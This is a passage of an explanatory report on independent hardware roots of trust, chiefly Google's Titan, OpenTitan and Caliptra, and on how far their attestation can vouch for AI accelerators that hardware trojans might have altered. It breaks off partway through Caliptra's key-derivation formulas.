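# Independent root-of-trust chips such as Caliptra and Titan when the AI accelerator itself is suspect

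## How a chip proves what it is running, and what a hardware trojan is

A root of trust is the hardware that everything else in a computer has to assume behaves correctly. In a modern server, it usually records which firmware the machine loaded at start-up and signs a report of that record for a remote party. Firmware is the low-level code a device loads at start-up, and either the owner or an intruder can change it after manufacture. Google's Titan is a discrete root of trust, meaning a separate chip on the circuit board. Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started together, is an integrated one, meaning a block of circuitry inside the processor or accelerator it reports on.

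An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, that does the bulk arithmetic of AI training and inference. Accelerators handle confidential material, especially customers' data and the weights of commercial models, which are the numbers that make up a trained system. The owners of that material can use a signed report on a machine's firmware to decide whether that machine may receive it. But if somebody altered the accelerator's circuits before the chip went on sale, a valid report may prove much less than its reader supposes.

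### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a hash algorithm secure if it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two files that produce the same one. Changing a single bit of a firmware image will almost certainly change its hash, so a few dozen bytes can identify many megabytes of code. A hash that a machine takes of code or configuration before using it is called a measurement, as in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022). The term is a little unfortunate, because this kind of measurement detects no physical property of the chip.

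Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of a private key can sign a document, normally by signing its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The standard also warns that conforming to it does not make a particular implementation secure, and that using a conforming product does not secure the system around it. A valid signature proves that something with access to the private key produced it, but does not prove that the signer is trustworthy.

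A public key is only a number, so anyone checking a signature needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on, until the chain reaches a key that the checker already holds and trusts. For a chip, the manufacturer's root key might sign a certificate for a product line's key, which signs a certificate for the key inside one device. The checker also has to find out whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain.

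### Secure boot and measured boot

A machine might start in three stages. The processor first runs code from read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. The ROM code loads a bootloader from a flash chip, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses much the same example.

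Secure boot stops this machine from running unsigned code. The ROM contains the manufacturer's public key and uses it to check the bootloader's signature before starting the bootloader. If the check fails, the machine stops. Otherwise, the bootloader starts and checks the kernel in the same way. If an intruder overwrites the kernel in flash, the machine will not start.

Measured boot refuses nothing. In the account of *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, each stage merely records the hash of the next one in a trusted place, where somebody can check it later. On many servers that place is a register in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend it, which means that the TPM joins the new hash to the old contents, hashes the pair, and stores the result. If R₀ is the register's value at power-on,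 H the hash function and ‖ the joining of two strings, then:

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(bootloader))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(kernel))

Suppose the intruder's kernel does start. The bootloader extended the register with that kernel's hash before handing over control. The malicious kernel can keep extending the register, but to reach the value a clean kernel would have left, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the ROM then starts measuring again.

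Secure boot and measured boot cover each other's weaknesses. Secure boot will accept an old kernel with a known security hole, because its signature is still valid, unless the machine also keeps a list of versions to reject. Measured boot reveals the old kernel, because its hash differs from the current one's. But measured boot offers no protection until someone reads the register and acts on it.

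Bartock and colleagues describe this arrangement as a chain of trust, in which every stage measures the next before passing control to it. Nothing measures the ROM, where the chain begins. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, says in its definition, reproduced in the book section *Trust*, that a root of trust "must always behave in the expected manner because its misbehavior cannot be detected". NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* adds that such components must be secure by design. The maker is responsible for meeting that requirement, and the entry gives the customer no way to test it. Bartock and colleagues note that an intruder can rewrite a root of trust that consists only of firmware, whereas nobody can patch one that is fixed in hardware. They advise keeping it as small as possible.

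### Remote attestation

Attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and measurements, which a remote party checks. Birkholz and colleagues divide the process into roles. The *attester* is the device in question, here the three-stage machine. It produces *evidence*, a normally signed set of claims about itself, such as the value of R₂. The *verifier* checks the evidence against *reference values*, the measurements it expects, which usually come from the manufacturer. The *relying party* uses the verifier's result to make a decision. One organisation can have several of these roles. The manufacturer is commonly also the *endorser*, using a certificate to vouch that the device collects and signs its claims properly.

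A company might rent the machine from a cloud provider to run a language model. The model's encrypted weights are already on the machine's disk, and the company has the decryption key. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, in which the device's own customer is a possible attacker. The exchange could go as follows.

1. The company's verifier picks a long random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the machine as a challenge.
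2. The machine's attesting circuit gathers the nonce, the register value R₂ and a fresh public key whose private half stays inside the machine. It signs all of this with its attestation key and returns it with the certificate chain.
3. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key, looks for revocations, and checks the signature.
4. It compares the nonce in the evidence with the one it sent. A match rules out a replay of last month's report, from before an intruder got in.
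5. It computes for itself what R₂ ought to be, from the reference values for the bootloader and the kernel, and compares.
6. If everything agrees, the company's key server, acting as relying party, encrypts the decryption key with the machine's fresh public key and sends it over. Only the holder of the private half can open it.

Step 6 relies on the reference values and the nonce. A match with the reference values shows that the firmware is what the manufacturer published, though it may have bugs. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have collected its claims long before it signs them. The toy machine measured its kernel when it started, perhaps months ago. If an intruder has since taken over the running kernel through a memory bug, R₂ is still the same.

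The attestation key is the other weak spot, since anyone who extracts it can sign evidence for a machine that does not exist. If the manufacturer generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, every system that handles the key must keep it secret. If the chip generates its own key, the private half never has to leave the chip, but someone must make sure the public half isn't swapped before it is certified, or the manufacturer could end up certifying an attacker's key. (Caliptra and some other designs also derive keys from the measurements themselves, using a scheme called DICE.) Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. Because the factory steps happen before the customer sees the chip, the customer can do little more than choose whether to trust them.

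### Confidential computing

In this example, the cloud provider owns the machine and has full administrative rights. Encryption protects the weights on the disk and on the network, but a processor has to compute on plain data, so an ordinary operator could read the weights from memory while they are in use. Confidential computing addresses this by running code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. On recent AMD and Intel server processors, a TEE can be an entire virtual machine. The processor denies the operator's software access to the virtual machine's memory and encrypts the data it writes to the memory chips. Nvidia extended the idea to GPUs with its H100 in 2023.

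A trusted execution environment (TEE) needs attestation because, without a signed report, a customer could not tell a real TEE from a program imitating one. Attestation also needs the TEE in this setting, because otherwise the operator could read the decryption key that the customer sends to the machine. Together they let the customer stop trusting the operator and instead trust the chip maker, whose circuits both enforce the isolation and sign the report that it is on.

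### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is malicious circuitry that somebody adds to a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. It normally consists of a trigger, which waits for some condition, and a payload, which does the damage. *AdaTest* (2022) illustrates this with nearly the smallest circuit possible, an AND gate for the trigger and an XOR gate for the payload. If *s* is the signal under attack and *a* and *b* are two other signals in the chip, the result is:

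output = *s* XOR (*a* AND *b*)

The output equals *s*, and the chip works as its designers intended, unless *a* and *b* are both 1, in which case the output flips. If *s* carried the result of a permission check, the flip would turn a refusal into a grant.

With two random inputs, this trigger would fire a quarter of the time, and a basic test would expose it. A competent attacker therefore builds the trigger from rare conditions and keeps the extra gates off the signal paths that limit the chip's speed, so that delay, power draw and electromagnetic emissions hardly change. If the trigger compares 64 signals with one secret pattern, a tester applying a billion random patterns every second would wait nearly 600 years, on average, for a match. Other triggers don't depend on a pattern, such as the counter that sets off the time bomb in *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical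 Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023). Some trojans have no trigger and are always on. According to *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022), these must leave the chip's normal function alone to stay hidden, and can work through things like temperature or current.

A trojan's payload can leak secrets, corrupt results or bypass a security check. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) cites a commercial example, the Rosenbridge backdoor in VIA's C3 processor, where a particular sequence of instructions gave a program access to the processor's privileged mode. The backdoor shows what a trojan's owner would gain, though not that an attacker planted the circuit.

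Adding such a circuit to the three-stage machine does not change a byte of the bootloader or kernel, so their hashes and R₂ stay the same. An accelerator with malicious logic can therefore pass every attestation check.

### Where a trojan can enter

Chip designers license many ready-made blocks from other firms, often as RTL, the source code of a chip's logic. A trojan in such a block spreads to every chip that includes the block, and in general, inserting a trojan earlier reaches more chips at lower cost to the attacker. The buyer may have trouble finding it. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018), for example, assumes that the firm assembling the chip has only black-box knowledge of the blocks it buys.

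The assembled design then goes through software that translates RTL into gates and gates into a physical layout. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) lists these vendor-supplied tools among the ways an attacker could get in, because a tampered tool could insert gates that no engineer wrote. The designer's own staff can edit the source directly, and so can contractors hired to add the circuitry that makes a chip testable, because they have access to the whole design.

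The foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, receives the finished layout. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) classifies the changes a dishonest foundry can make as adding, substituting or removing components. Adding components is hard because the attacker has to find empty space on a crowded die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and run a wire from there to a signal worth attacking. The makers of the masks that print the layout onto silicon have a similar opportunity. Packaging and testing come last. A package may hold several dies, so a packaging company could add another. Testing is often when a chip receives the identity it later uses to sign its reports.

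No defence covers this whole route. The 2018 work treats licensed blocks and test contractors as untrusted, and the design tools and the firm that assembles the chip as trusted. It leaves the foundry out of scope because only checks on finished silicon could catch a trojan inserted there. Palumbo and Salvador distrust the supplier of licensed blocks and trust the foundry, while the 2019 framework assumes a trusted layout and an untrusted foundry. Each choice is defensible for its problem, but someone told only that a chip "resists hardware trojans" does not know which one its makers adopted.

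### Three questions for any root of trust

A root of trust usually measures firmware and some configuration settings. A 2023 presentation of Caliptra at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, compared the design to a door that records what enters a room but not the room's décor. A hardware trojan is already in the chip's circuitry before measurement begins, so the measurements don't capture it.

A chip's proof of what it is running depends on which circuit does the measuring. A TPM, for instance, stores measurements but does not collect them, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, so some other component has to supply them. If that component belongs to a suspect accelerator, the TPM will store whatever hash the accelerator sends and produce a valid signature on it, even if the hash is false.

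An integrated root of trust generally shares a foundry, design tools and a packaging line with the accelerator around it, so one dishonest supplier could tamper with both. A discrete chip from a different supplier avoids that danger, but because it sits outside the accelerator, it can monitor only what the accelerator sends over the wires between them.

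## Google's Titan and its open counterpart OpenTitan: a separate chip that checks boot firmware

Titan is a small microcontroller that Google designed for its own data centres. The first chips date from 2014, and Google presented them publicly in 2017. Each has a processor, memory, cryptographic circuits and a random number generator, and Google fits them to servers, network equipment and other devices. *Google's Titan* (McLellan, 2018) reports a Hot Chips talk in which Google's Scott Johnson explained that a company with millions of servers cannot inspect them all by eye, so it needs another way to verify that each machine belongs to the company and boots the company's code.

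A processor usually fetches its first firmware from a flash chip over the Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI) bus, a simple and fairly slow connection. Google places Titan between the two, so the firmware has to pass through Titan to reach the processor. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes that processor as either the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administers the server, or a companion chip of the CPU. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, uses the general term "application processor", which may be a CPU, a BMC or a machine learning accelerator.

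### The boot sequence

Google Cloud divides the start-up of a machine with Titan into seven steps.

1. Titan holds the application processor in reset, so that it cannot execute anything. Titan's own internal processor meanwhile runs code from its boot ROM.
2. Titan runs a self-test to check that nobody has tampered with its memory, including the ROM.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes the identity of that firmware into the keys that the chip derives.
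4. The boot ROM loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware reads the application processor's boot flash over the SPI bus and checks the signature on its contents. Until the check succeeds, Titan blocks the processor's access to the flash.
6. Titan releases the processor from reset, and the processor boots.
7. The processor's firmware does further configuration and may launch more boot images. It can measure these images and send the results to Titan.

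McLellan's report of the 2018 talk describes how Titan handles failures. Titan tests its logic circuits and memory, and if either test fails, the system stays in reset. The chip keeps two copies of its bootloader and two of its firmware, so that Google can update one while the other runs. It tries the newer copy first and falls back on the other if the signature is wrong. If both copies fail, it freezes. After start-up, Titan continues to monitor the flash for unsigned firmware, according to Cutress (2018) in *Hot Chips 2018*. Google Cloud adds that Titan checks the signature on every firmware update before the image reaches the flash chip.

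Google calls the result first-instruction integrity. As Savagaonkar and Porter define it, Google knows which boot firmware and operating system a machine started, from the first instruction. It also knows which patches the CPU may have fetched beforehand for its microcode, the internal code with which a CPU carries out its instructions. This is possible because Titan reads the flash itself while the processor is still stopped, so an intruder's code has no chance to send it a false hash. A TPM, by contrast, has to accept the hashes that the processor's first code sends it, even if an intruder has replaced that code.

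Titan guarantees less than the term may suggest. It establishes which instructions are in the flash, but faithful execution depends on the processor. By step 7, the processor's own firmware supplies the measurements and Titan only receives them. This chain of trust is sound if the processor works as designed.

Titan's self-tests catch manufacturing defects and corrupted memory, but they would probably miss a trojan inside Titan that did nothing until triggered. A foundry able to add such a trojan could also alter the test circuits.

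### How each chip gets its identity

Titan's signatures are of little use unless Google can tell a real Titan from an imitation. Google addresses this at the plant where an outside company packages and tests the chips. Google Cloud says automated machinery does all the work there in a secure room. Cameras cover all four corners, nobody is present during the process, and the door is only for operational emergencies.

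An automated handler takes each new chip and presses it onto an array of pins that make electrical contact with it. The handler contains another Titan chip, the Scribe, under a layer of epoxy with tamper-evident markings. The Scribe sends the new chip provisioning firmware, and the new chip checks the firmware's signature against a public key in its ROM. The firmware then draws a number from the new chip's own random number generator and burns it into fuses, memory cells that a chip can write only once. The chip derives all its later keys from this secret number, which the Scribe cannot access.

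The new chip next computes a public key from its secret and puts that key in a short file, the personalization manifest. The chip authenticates the file with a class key that Google's engineers wrote into the RTL. The Scribe then signs the manifest, which goes into a Google registry. When a machine later joins the production network, Google's systems look up its Titan's public key in the registry, where a counterfeit chip would not have an entry.

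Stealing a Scribe would gain a thief little, because it holds its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power. At every power-on, it has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt the copy. Google registers each Scribe's key in an in-person ceremony that requires a set number of designated people.

Fuses also record a chip's life cycle stage. McLellan lists six states: raw, test, development, production, return for repair, and permanently disabled. A chip can only move forwards through them. In the raw state no features are enabled, so stolen wafers are useless. A development chip from the laboratory can never become a production chip.

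This procedure largely prevents anyone from swapping a public key before the manufacturer certifies it. It guards against dishonest staff and stolen equipment at the packaging plant, but it assumes that the chip was not compromised before it arrived. If a foundry had altered Titan's random number generator to produce the output of a cipher whose key the attacker knows, the numbers would still pass any ordinary statistical test. The chip would burn one of them into its fuses, the Scribe would sign the resulting public key, and the registry would accept it. The attacker could then generate likely secrets until one matched the public key, and sign reports in that Titan's name.

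Google guarded against such an attack mainly at the design stage. Savagaonkar and Porter write that the company designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chances of hardware backdoors. According to Cutress's 2018 notes on a question session, Google's speaker said that the chip generates its own keys, so the manufacturer cannot interfere with them, and that a long series of manufacturing tests guarantees its correctness. This is a good answer if the manufacturer's staff handle a finished chip, but a weaker one if the manufacturer has changed the circuits. Asked whether the fabs or the CPU would be the next weak layer, the speaker replied that software was the weakest link. That was a sensible ranking for a cloud company in 2018, but it doesn't show that the factories are safe.

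### Sealing credentials to a measured boot

Every production machine at Google has a machine credential, which consists of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check one another's certificates before exchanging traffic, so a machine that cannot use its credential is shut out of the cluster. Titan ties the credential to the software that the machine has booted, as Google Cloud explains in an account of boot integrity last updated in May 2024.

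Suppose researchers find a security hole in kernel version A, and Google wants to update a machine to version B. Google's automation software starts the update and sends the credential service the versions to expect. The credential service requests a sealing key from the machine's Titan. The key comes with a policy that Titan will use it only if the machine has booted version B. The service checks this policy against the versions it received from the automation software. If they match, it issues a new credential, encrypts it with the sealing key and leaves the encrypted copy on the machine's disk.

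At the next boot, each layer measures the one above it, from Titan through the boot firmware and the kernel to ordinary programs. Titan decrypts the credential only if the measurements satisfy the policy. If an intruder has put kernel A back, the credential stays encrypted. Google has also revoked the old credential, so the machine gets no jobs or user data until it is repaired. Google Cloud describes this as implicit attestation. The machine does not have to send a report, because its ability to use the credential is evidence of what it booted.

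Titan's own firmware can have bugs too, and the sealing scheme allows for them. Each firmware release has a version number. Titan's hardware lets firmware of version *x* obtain the chip's keys for every version up to and including *x*, but for none above it. A hash chain is a common way to get this behaviour. Let K₅ be the key for version 5 and H a hash function:

K₄ = H(K₅), K₃ = H(K₄), and so on.

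Firmware that receives K₅ can compute all the older keys and open anything sealed to them, but firmware that receives K₄ cannot feasibly compute K₅, because that would mean running the hash backwards. If Google finds a serious bug in version 4, it releases version 5 and seals new credentials to K₅, so a Titan still running version 4 cannot open them. Google can therefore recover from a flaw in Titan's firmware without replacing the chip, as long as the flaw is not in the ROM or the circuits.

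Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* adds an explicit check before a machine receives work. Many of Google's machines now have several roots of trust, each responsible for one part, such as the main CPU or a network card with its own processor. The job scheduler can challenge all of them with fresh nonces and compare their signed measurements with a policy for that machine. The policy lists the identity of each root of trust, the firmware version it should be running, and the reference values for each boot stage. The BMC relays the messages but cannot forge them. Most failures come from bugs in Google's own software updates rather than from attacks, so a rising number of failures automatically halts an update.

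The weak point of a separate chip is its wiring to the CPU. Google's threat model includes an attacker who places an interposer, a device that reads or changes signals, between the CPU and Titan to capture the credential after Titan decrypts it. This is one reason Google also uses Caliptra, a root of trust on the processor's own die.

### What Titan can observe of an accelerator

When the application processor is an accelerator, Titan reads every byte of its boot firmware before the accelerator can run it. Someone who rewrites the firmware on an accelerator card gets no further than step 5. Replacing the whole flash chip also fails, because the new chip's contents still have to pass Titan's check. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists this attack among those that Titan should defeat. The accelerator plays no part in the measurement, so even a malicious one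 cannot make Titan sign a false hash of the boot flash.

Titan depends on the accelerator to report what it loads later, so an altered accelerator could load one firmware image at step 7 and report the hash of another.

Titan has no access to the accelerator's work once computation begins. Google (2025) rates its Ironwood TPU at 4,614 trillion low-precision operations a second, with up to 7.3 terabytes a second moving between the chip and its memory. That traffic stays within the package and never crosses the boot bus. Titan, which drew about 15 milliwatts in 2018, could not check a meaningful share of it even with a direct connection.

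A foundry could alter an accelerator so that a rare input makes it copy model weights into memory that an attacker's program can read. If the flash contains the genuine firmware, Titan verifies the signature, releases the accelerator from reset and signs a correct measurement, but the weights still leak. The altered circuit could also ignore part of the firmware, such as the instruction that turns on a memory protection, because Titan can ensure that the accelerator receives the right firmware but not that it executes it correctly.

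Titan's signature also does not establish the accelerator's identity, because the key in Google's registry belongs to the Titan chip. If somebody replaced the accelerator with a lookalike, Titan's key and certificate would not change, so the signature does not rule out a swap. Google's controls on physical access make such a swap difficult. An integrated root of trust has its key on the accelerator's own die, and Google lists one among Ironwood's features.

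Google Cloud claims more broadly that the whole architecture around Titan should let it identify and isolate a chip whose behaviour an attacker has compromised in a running system. The chip-integrity controls described in the same document mostly check firmware, configuration and identity, which a hardware trojan leaves unchanged. Other controls would limit the damage, for example by requiring credentials from several separate services to reach further machines, but they would do little for a customer whose weights are on the compromised accelerator.

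### What OpenTitan publishes

Google's Titan is proprietary, so outsiders have to trust the company's description of it. Johnson said in 2018 that the basic security mechanisms and the digital logic were commodities, and therefore good candidates for open-sourcing. Google launched OpenTitan with lowRISC, a Cambridge non-profit that now manages the project, and announced it publicly in 2019. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* calls it a "clean room" design, created from the ground up. Because it does not use Titan's source code, a clean audit of OpenTitan would not show what is inside the older Titan chips in Google's servers.

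OpenTitan has several versions. Earl Grey is a complete discrete chip and can do everything the TPM specification requires. Darjeeling is an integrated root of trust, a block for use inside a larger SoC. Peppermint, a smaller integrated version for wearables and similar devices, is still in design.

Anyone can download OpenTitan's RTL under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The firmware and documentation are also open, and according to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), so are the test programs and the infrastructure for running them. The project also publishes its threat model and a catalogue of tests for physical attacks on the finished chip, which outsiders can use to repeat published measurements.

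lowRISC explains that to make a chip from the OpenTitan repository, a manufacturer also needs analog circuits, such as the entropy source that supplies random numbers, and foundry components, such as memories and power circuits. These are proprietary and usually closed. The masks used to print a commercial Earl Grey chip include them, so nobody can reproduce those masks from the public files, or use the files alone to predict exactly what the finished silicon should look like.

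The largest closed part is the Analog Sensor Top. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* documents its connections to the open logic in detail, but its internal circuits are not public. They generate the chip's clocks, regulate its power, and contain the raw random number generator and the sensors that detect physical tampering. Nuvoton, the Taiwanese company that makes Earl Grey, controls whether most of the countermeasures are on.

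OpenTitan's random numbers come from a closed analog block, which is a concern for anyone worried about trojans because the chip's secrets are made from those numbers. A predictable generator could therefore undermine OpenTitan just as it could undermine Titan. The open logic around the generator can monitor the quality of its output, but a well-made cipher stream looks random to anyone without the key. A vendor could reduce the risk by letting an outside laboratory examine the analog block, or by mixing in randomness from a second source.

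Only members get OpenTitan's full verification reports, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026). Higher tiers also get the integration and certification documents, and the top tier adds the checklists for tape-out (the release of a finished design to the factory) and early notice of vulnerabilities. A separate tier is free for universities and non-profit organisations, with negotiable benefits. These restrictions don't cover the logic itself, but members can see better than the public how thoroughly the project has tested it.

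OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* covers attackers with physical access during manufacture and insiders who compromise the step that gives each chip its identity. It also covers attackers who measure a chip's power consumption to extract keys, or who fire lasers at it to make it skip an instruction. Its list of attack methods does not include a foundry that adds circuits to the design. That omission is understandable, since careful RTL design cannot prevent such an attack, but it means that OpenTitan's countermeasures were designed for other attacks.

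OpenTitan's openness does help against a trojan in the source, because researchers, competing chip makers and customers can all read the RTL and could catch a backdoor that an engineer had slipped in. OpenTitan's *Security* also guarantees that a customer who takes ownership of the finished chip can replace the previous owner's keys and anchor attestation in its own. The customer then no longer needs the vendor's approval for each firmware update. However, the maker's certificate is still the only evidence that the hardware is authentic, and a maker who had altered the chip would issue the same certificate.

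### Tests, audits and flaws

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports more than 90% functional and code coverage for both the individual blocks and the whole Earl Grey design, with over 40,000 tests running every night. Coverage is the share of the design, or of its planned functions, that the tests have exercised. It is a good guide to ordinary bugs but less useful against a deliberate backdoor, because up to a tenth of the code may be untested, and the tests could miss a trigger that waits for one rare value even in a block they do exercise.

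A formal proof would go further than any number of tests because it shows that a property holds for every possible input. The published case for Earl Grey as a whole relies on testing, though, and a proof about the RTL would no longer apply if a foundry changed the circuits. A proof would be most useful for the boot ROM code, which nobody can patch after manufacture.

The main outside examination of the physical chip came from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on engineering samples and production chips, assuming a very capable attacker with physical access to the chip. The team etched and milled the packages to expose the die, then used the faint light that working transistors emit to find the security-critical parts. It tried to extract keys from side channels (unintended signals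 such as power consumption and electromagnetic radiation) and fired lasers at the circuits to disturb the flow of a program. The targets included the processor core, the memory and the cryptographic accelerators.

lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC Joins OpenTitan Coalition as an Official Security Testing Partner* (2026) reports that the evaluation led to "several hardening measures". Neither organisation lists the individual flaws behind those measures, so an outsider cannot judge how serious they were. The laboratory has a certificate for the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, but that certificate applies to the laboratory and does not rate the chip. Fraunhofer worked closely with the project, using test firmware from lowRISC, and has since become an official partner. It is still an outside laboratory, and publishing the test framework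 lets sceptics repeat the work.

These tests check whether an attacker can break a chip that matches its design. Fraunhofer does not describe comparing the production die with the layout, which is how one would look for circuits that are not in the design.

lowRISC has a disclosure policy for flaws that researchers find, and now also accepts reports through GitHub. European law will add to these. As lowRISC explains, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. After the Act takes full effect in December 2027, companies that sell products containing OpenTitan will have to tell lowRISC about any vulnerabilities they find in it and share their fixes.

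### Where the chips are in use

Nuvoton began producing Earl Grey in February 2025. On 4 March 2026 Google announced that the chip was shipping in commercially available Chromebooks. Google also said it was preparing the chip for its data centres and expected deployment there "later this year".

There is no public confirmation that Google's data centres use OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip. OpenTitan's July roadmap (2026) mentions Earl Grey shipping in Chromebooks, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) gives the same example in August. A more recent lowRISC page says Nuvoton's chips are "used in several Google products and services", which could include servers but does not name them. Fraunhofer's account is inconsistent, saying near the beginning that data-centre use is coming "soon" but referring near the end to chips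 "integrated into servers and Chromebooks". Google may have started the rollout without announcing it. Google's security documentation listed OpenTitan under Titan chips as early as September 2024, but production had not yet begun, so the entry cannot refer to deployed Earl Grey chips.

Darjeeling has gone into production separately, in server SoCs from the chip company Rivos. The project is now designing the next discrete chip, Earl Grey 2, and that work should continue through the first half of 2027. The current chip already checks its boot code with a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and Earl Grey 2 will extend this protection to attestation. Its hardware will also be able to limit which memory each piece of software can reach, to contain the memory bugs that account for more than half of the software flaws AI tools now find.

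An accelerator maker or cloud company that wanted Earl Grey on its own boards would find it hard to get. Google writes that customers can buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or make it themselves, but lowRISC says the existing chips "are not open-market parts". A company that made its own would have to license the closed components and find a foundry. The choice of foundry matters if the purpose is independence from the accelerator's supply chain. heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025) notes that Nuvoton has its own factories in Taiwan and Singapore, but that does not establish that either one makes Earl Grey's dies, so a buyer would have to ask.

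## Caliptra: an open root of trust built into the processor or accelerator

Caliptra's founders, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, released version 0.5 in 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, now hosts the code. The current specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers CPUs, GPUs, network cards and, since version 2.0, drives, memory modules and power supplies. (The name is Spanish for the root cap, the tip of a plant's root.)

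Anyone can contribute to the design or use it under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the four founding companies make the major technical decisions. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a conference presentation, describes a technical committee of these companies where such decisions need a three-quarters vote, so three founders can overrule the fourth. The committee also licenses the Caliptra trademark. To use the name for the full 2.x design, a chip maker must use the core and five surrounding blocks unchanged. The founders design chips themselves, so they enforce this rule partly against one another, and a customer cannot easily check whether the maker of a finished chip complied.

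The same presentation dates version 1.0, which provided identity, measurement and attestation, to February 2024, and version 1.1 to September 2024. Version 2.0, in April 2025, added signatures meant to withstand quantum computers and a larger "subsystem" that can control what the chip boots. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 RTL on 15 October 2025, with side-channel protection for the new cryptographic circuits and a scheme for managing storage drives' encryption keys. Version 2.2 is in development. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks for an October 2026 conference on two of version 2.2's additions, a USB connection for loading firmware and wider testing of the individual blocks.

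The CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than 1 mm² of a large chip, though the Caliptra specification has no gate count. On a die of 800 mm², close to the largest a factory can print, that is about a thousandth of the area. Even so, Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for checking chip designs, counted over 700 design files and more than 300,000 lines of RTL in Caliptra's source code.

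### Two ways to start a chip

Caliptra is built into a larger chip, called the SoC (system on a chip), which can be anything from a network controller to a large GPU. Every version of Caliptra supports passive mode, in which the SoC's own code measures the SoC's firmware and Caliptra stores and signs the results. If the SoC is an accelerator, startup could go as follows.

1. Power-on starts two processors, the accelerator's boot processor and a small one inside Caliptra. Each runs code from its own ROM.
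2. Caliptra's circuits recover the chip's secret from fuses, and its ROM derives identity keys from the secret. Caliptra then signals that it is ready for firmware.
3. The accelerator's ROM writes Caliptra's firmware into a mailbox, a memory buffer that the two sides share. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware's signatures, measures it and starts it.
4. The accelerator's ROM fetches the first stage of the accelerator's own firmware, hashes it, deposits the hash in Caliptra and then starts that stage.
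5. Each stage fetches, checks and measures the next, and deposits the measurement before handing over control.
6. When a remote verifier sends a nonce, Caliptra signs it with a key whose certificate contains the deposited measurements.

The accelerator may also load some of its own firmware before Caliptra's. Caliptra's ROM can hold up to eight measurements until its firmware is running. If the accelerator needs more than eight, it has to disable attestation until the next full restart because the record would be incomplete.

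Caliptra checks its own firmware in step 3. In steps 4 and 5, it accepts hashes from the accelerator, much as a TPM does, but never handles the firmware that was hashed.

Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra controls whether firmware may run. In this mode, the SoC includes a manufacturer control unit (MCU), a small processor for the chip maker's own firmware. A component on the board, typically the BMC, streams three files into the chip: Caliptra's firmware, a signed manifest of permitted image hashes, and the MCU's firmware. Caliptra authenticates its own firmware and the manifest. It copies the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU cannot yet reach, hashes it there and compares the result with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a bit that lets the MCU run the code. The MCU then fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and passes it through Caliptra's hashing circuit,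 and Caliptra sets a similar bit for each image it approves.

Subsystem mode is closer to Titan's approach than passive mode is, because Caliptra hashes the image's actual bytes and can refuse a bad image. In passive mode it would only sign a report about that image. Outside the subsystem, however, the chip maker has to build the logic that stops an unapproved image from running, and the CHIPS Alliance offers only recommendations for that logic.

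### Keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra derives its keys according to the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard. DICE mixes a measurement of each firmware stage into the secret used to derive that stage's key, so different firmware gets a different key.

The chain starts from the unique device secret (UDS), a random number for each chip. The fuses hold only an encrypted seed. At every cold start, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed, uses the UDS once and erases it. Let F be a one-way function, H a hash function, and HMAC a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. In simplified form, the chip computes four secrets:

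C₀ = F(UDS)

C₁ = HMAC(C₀, field entropy)

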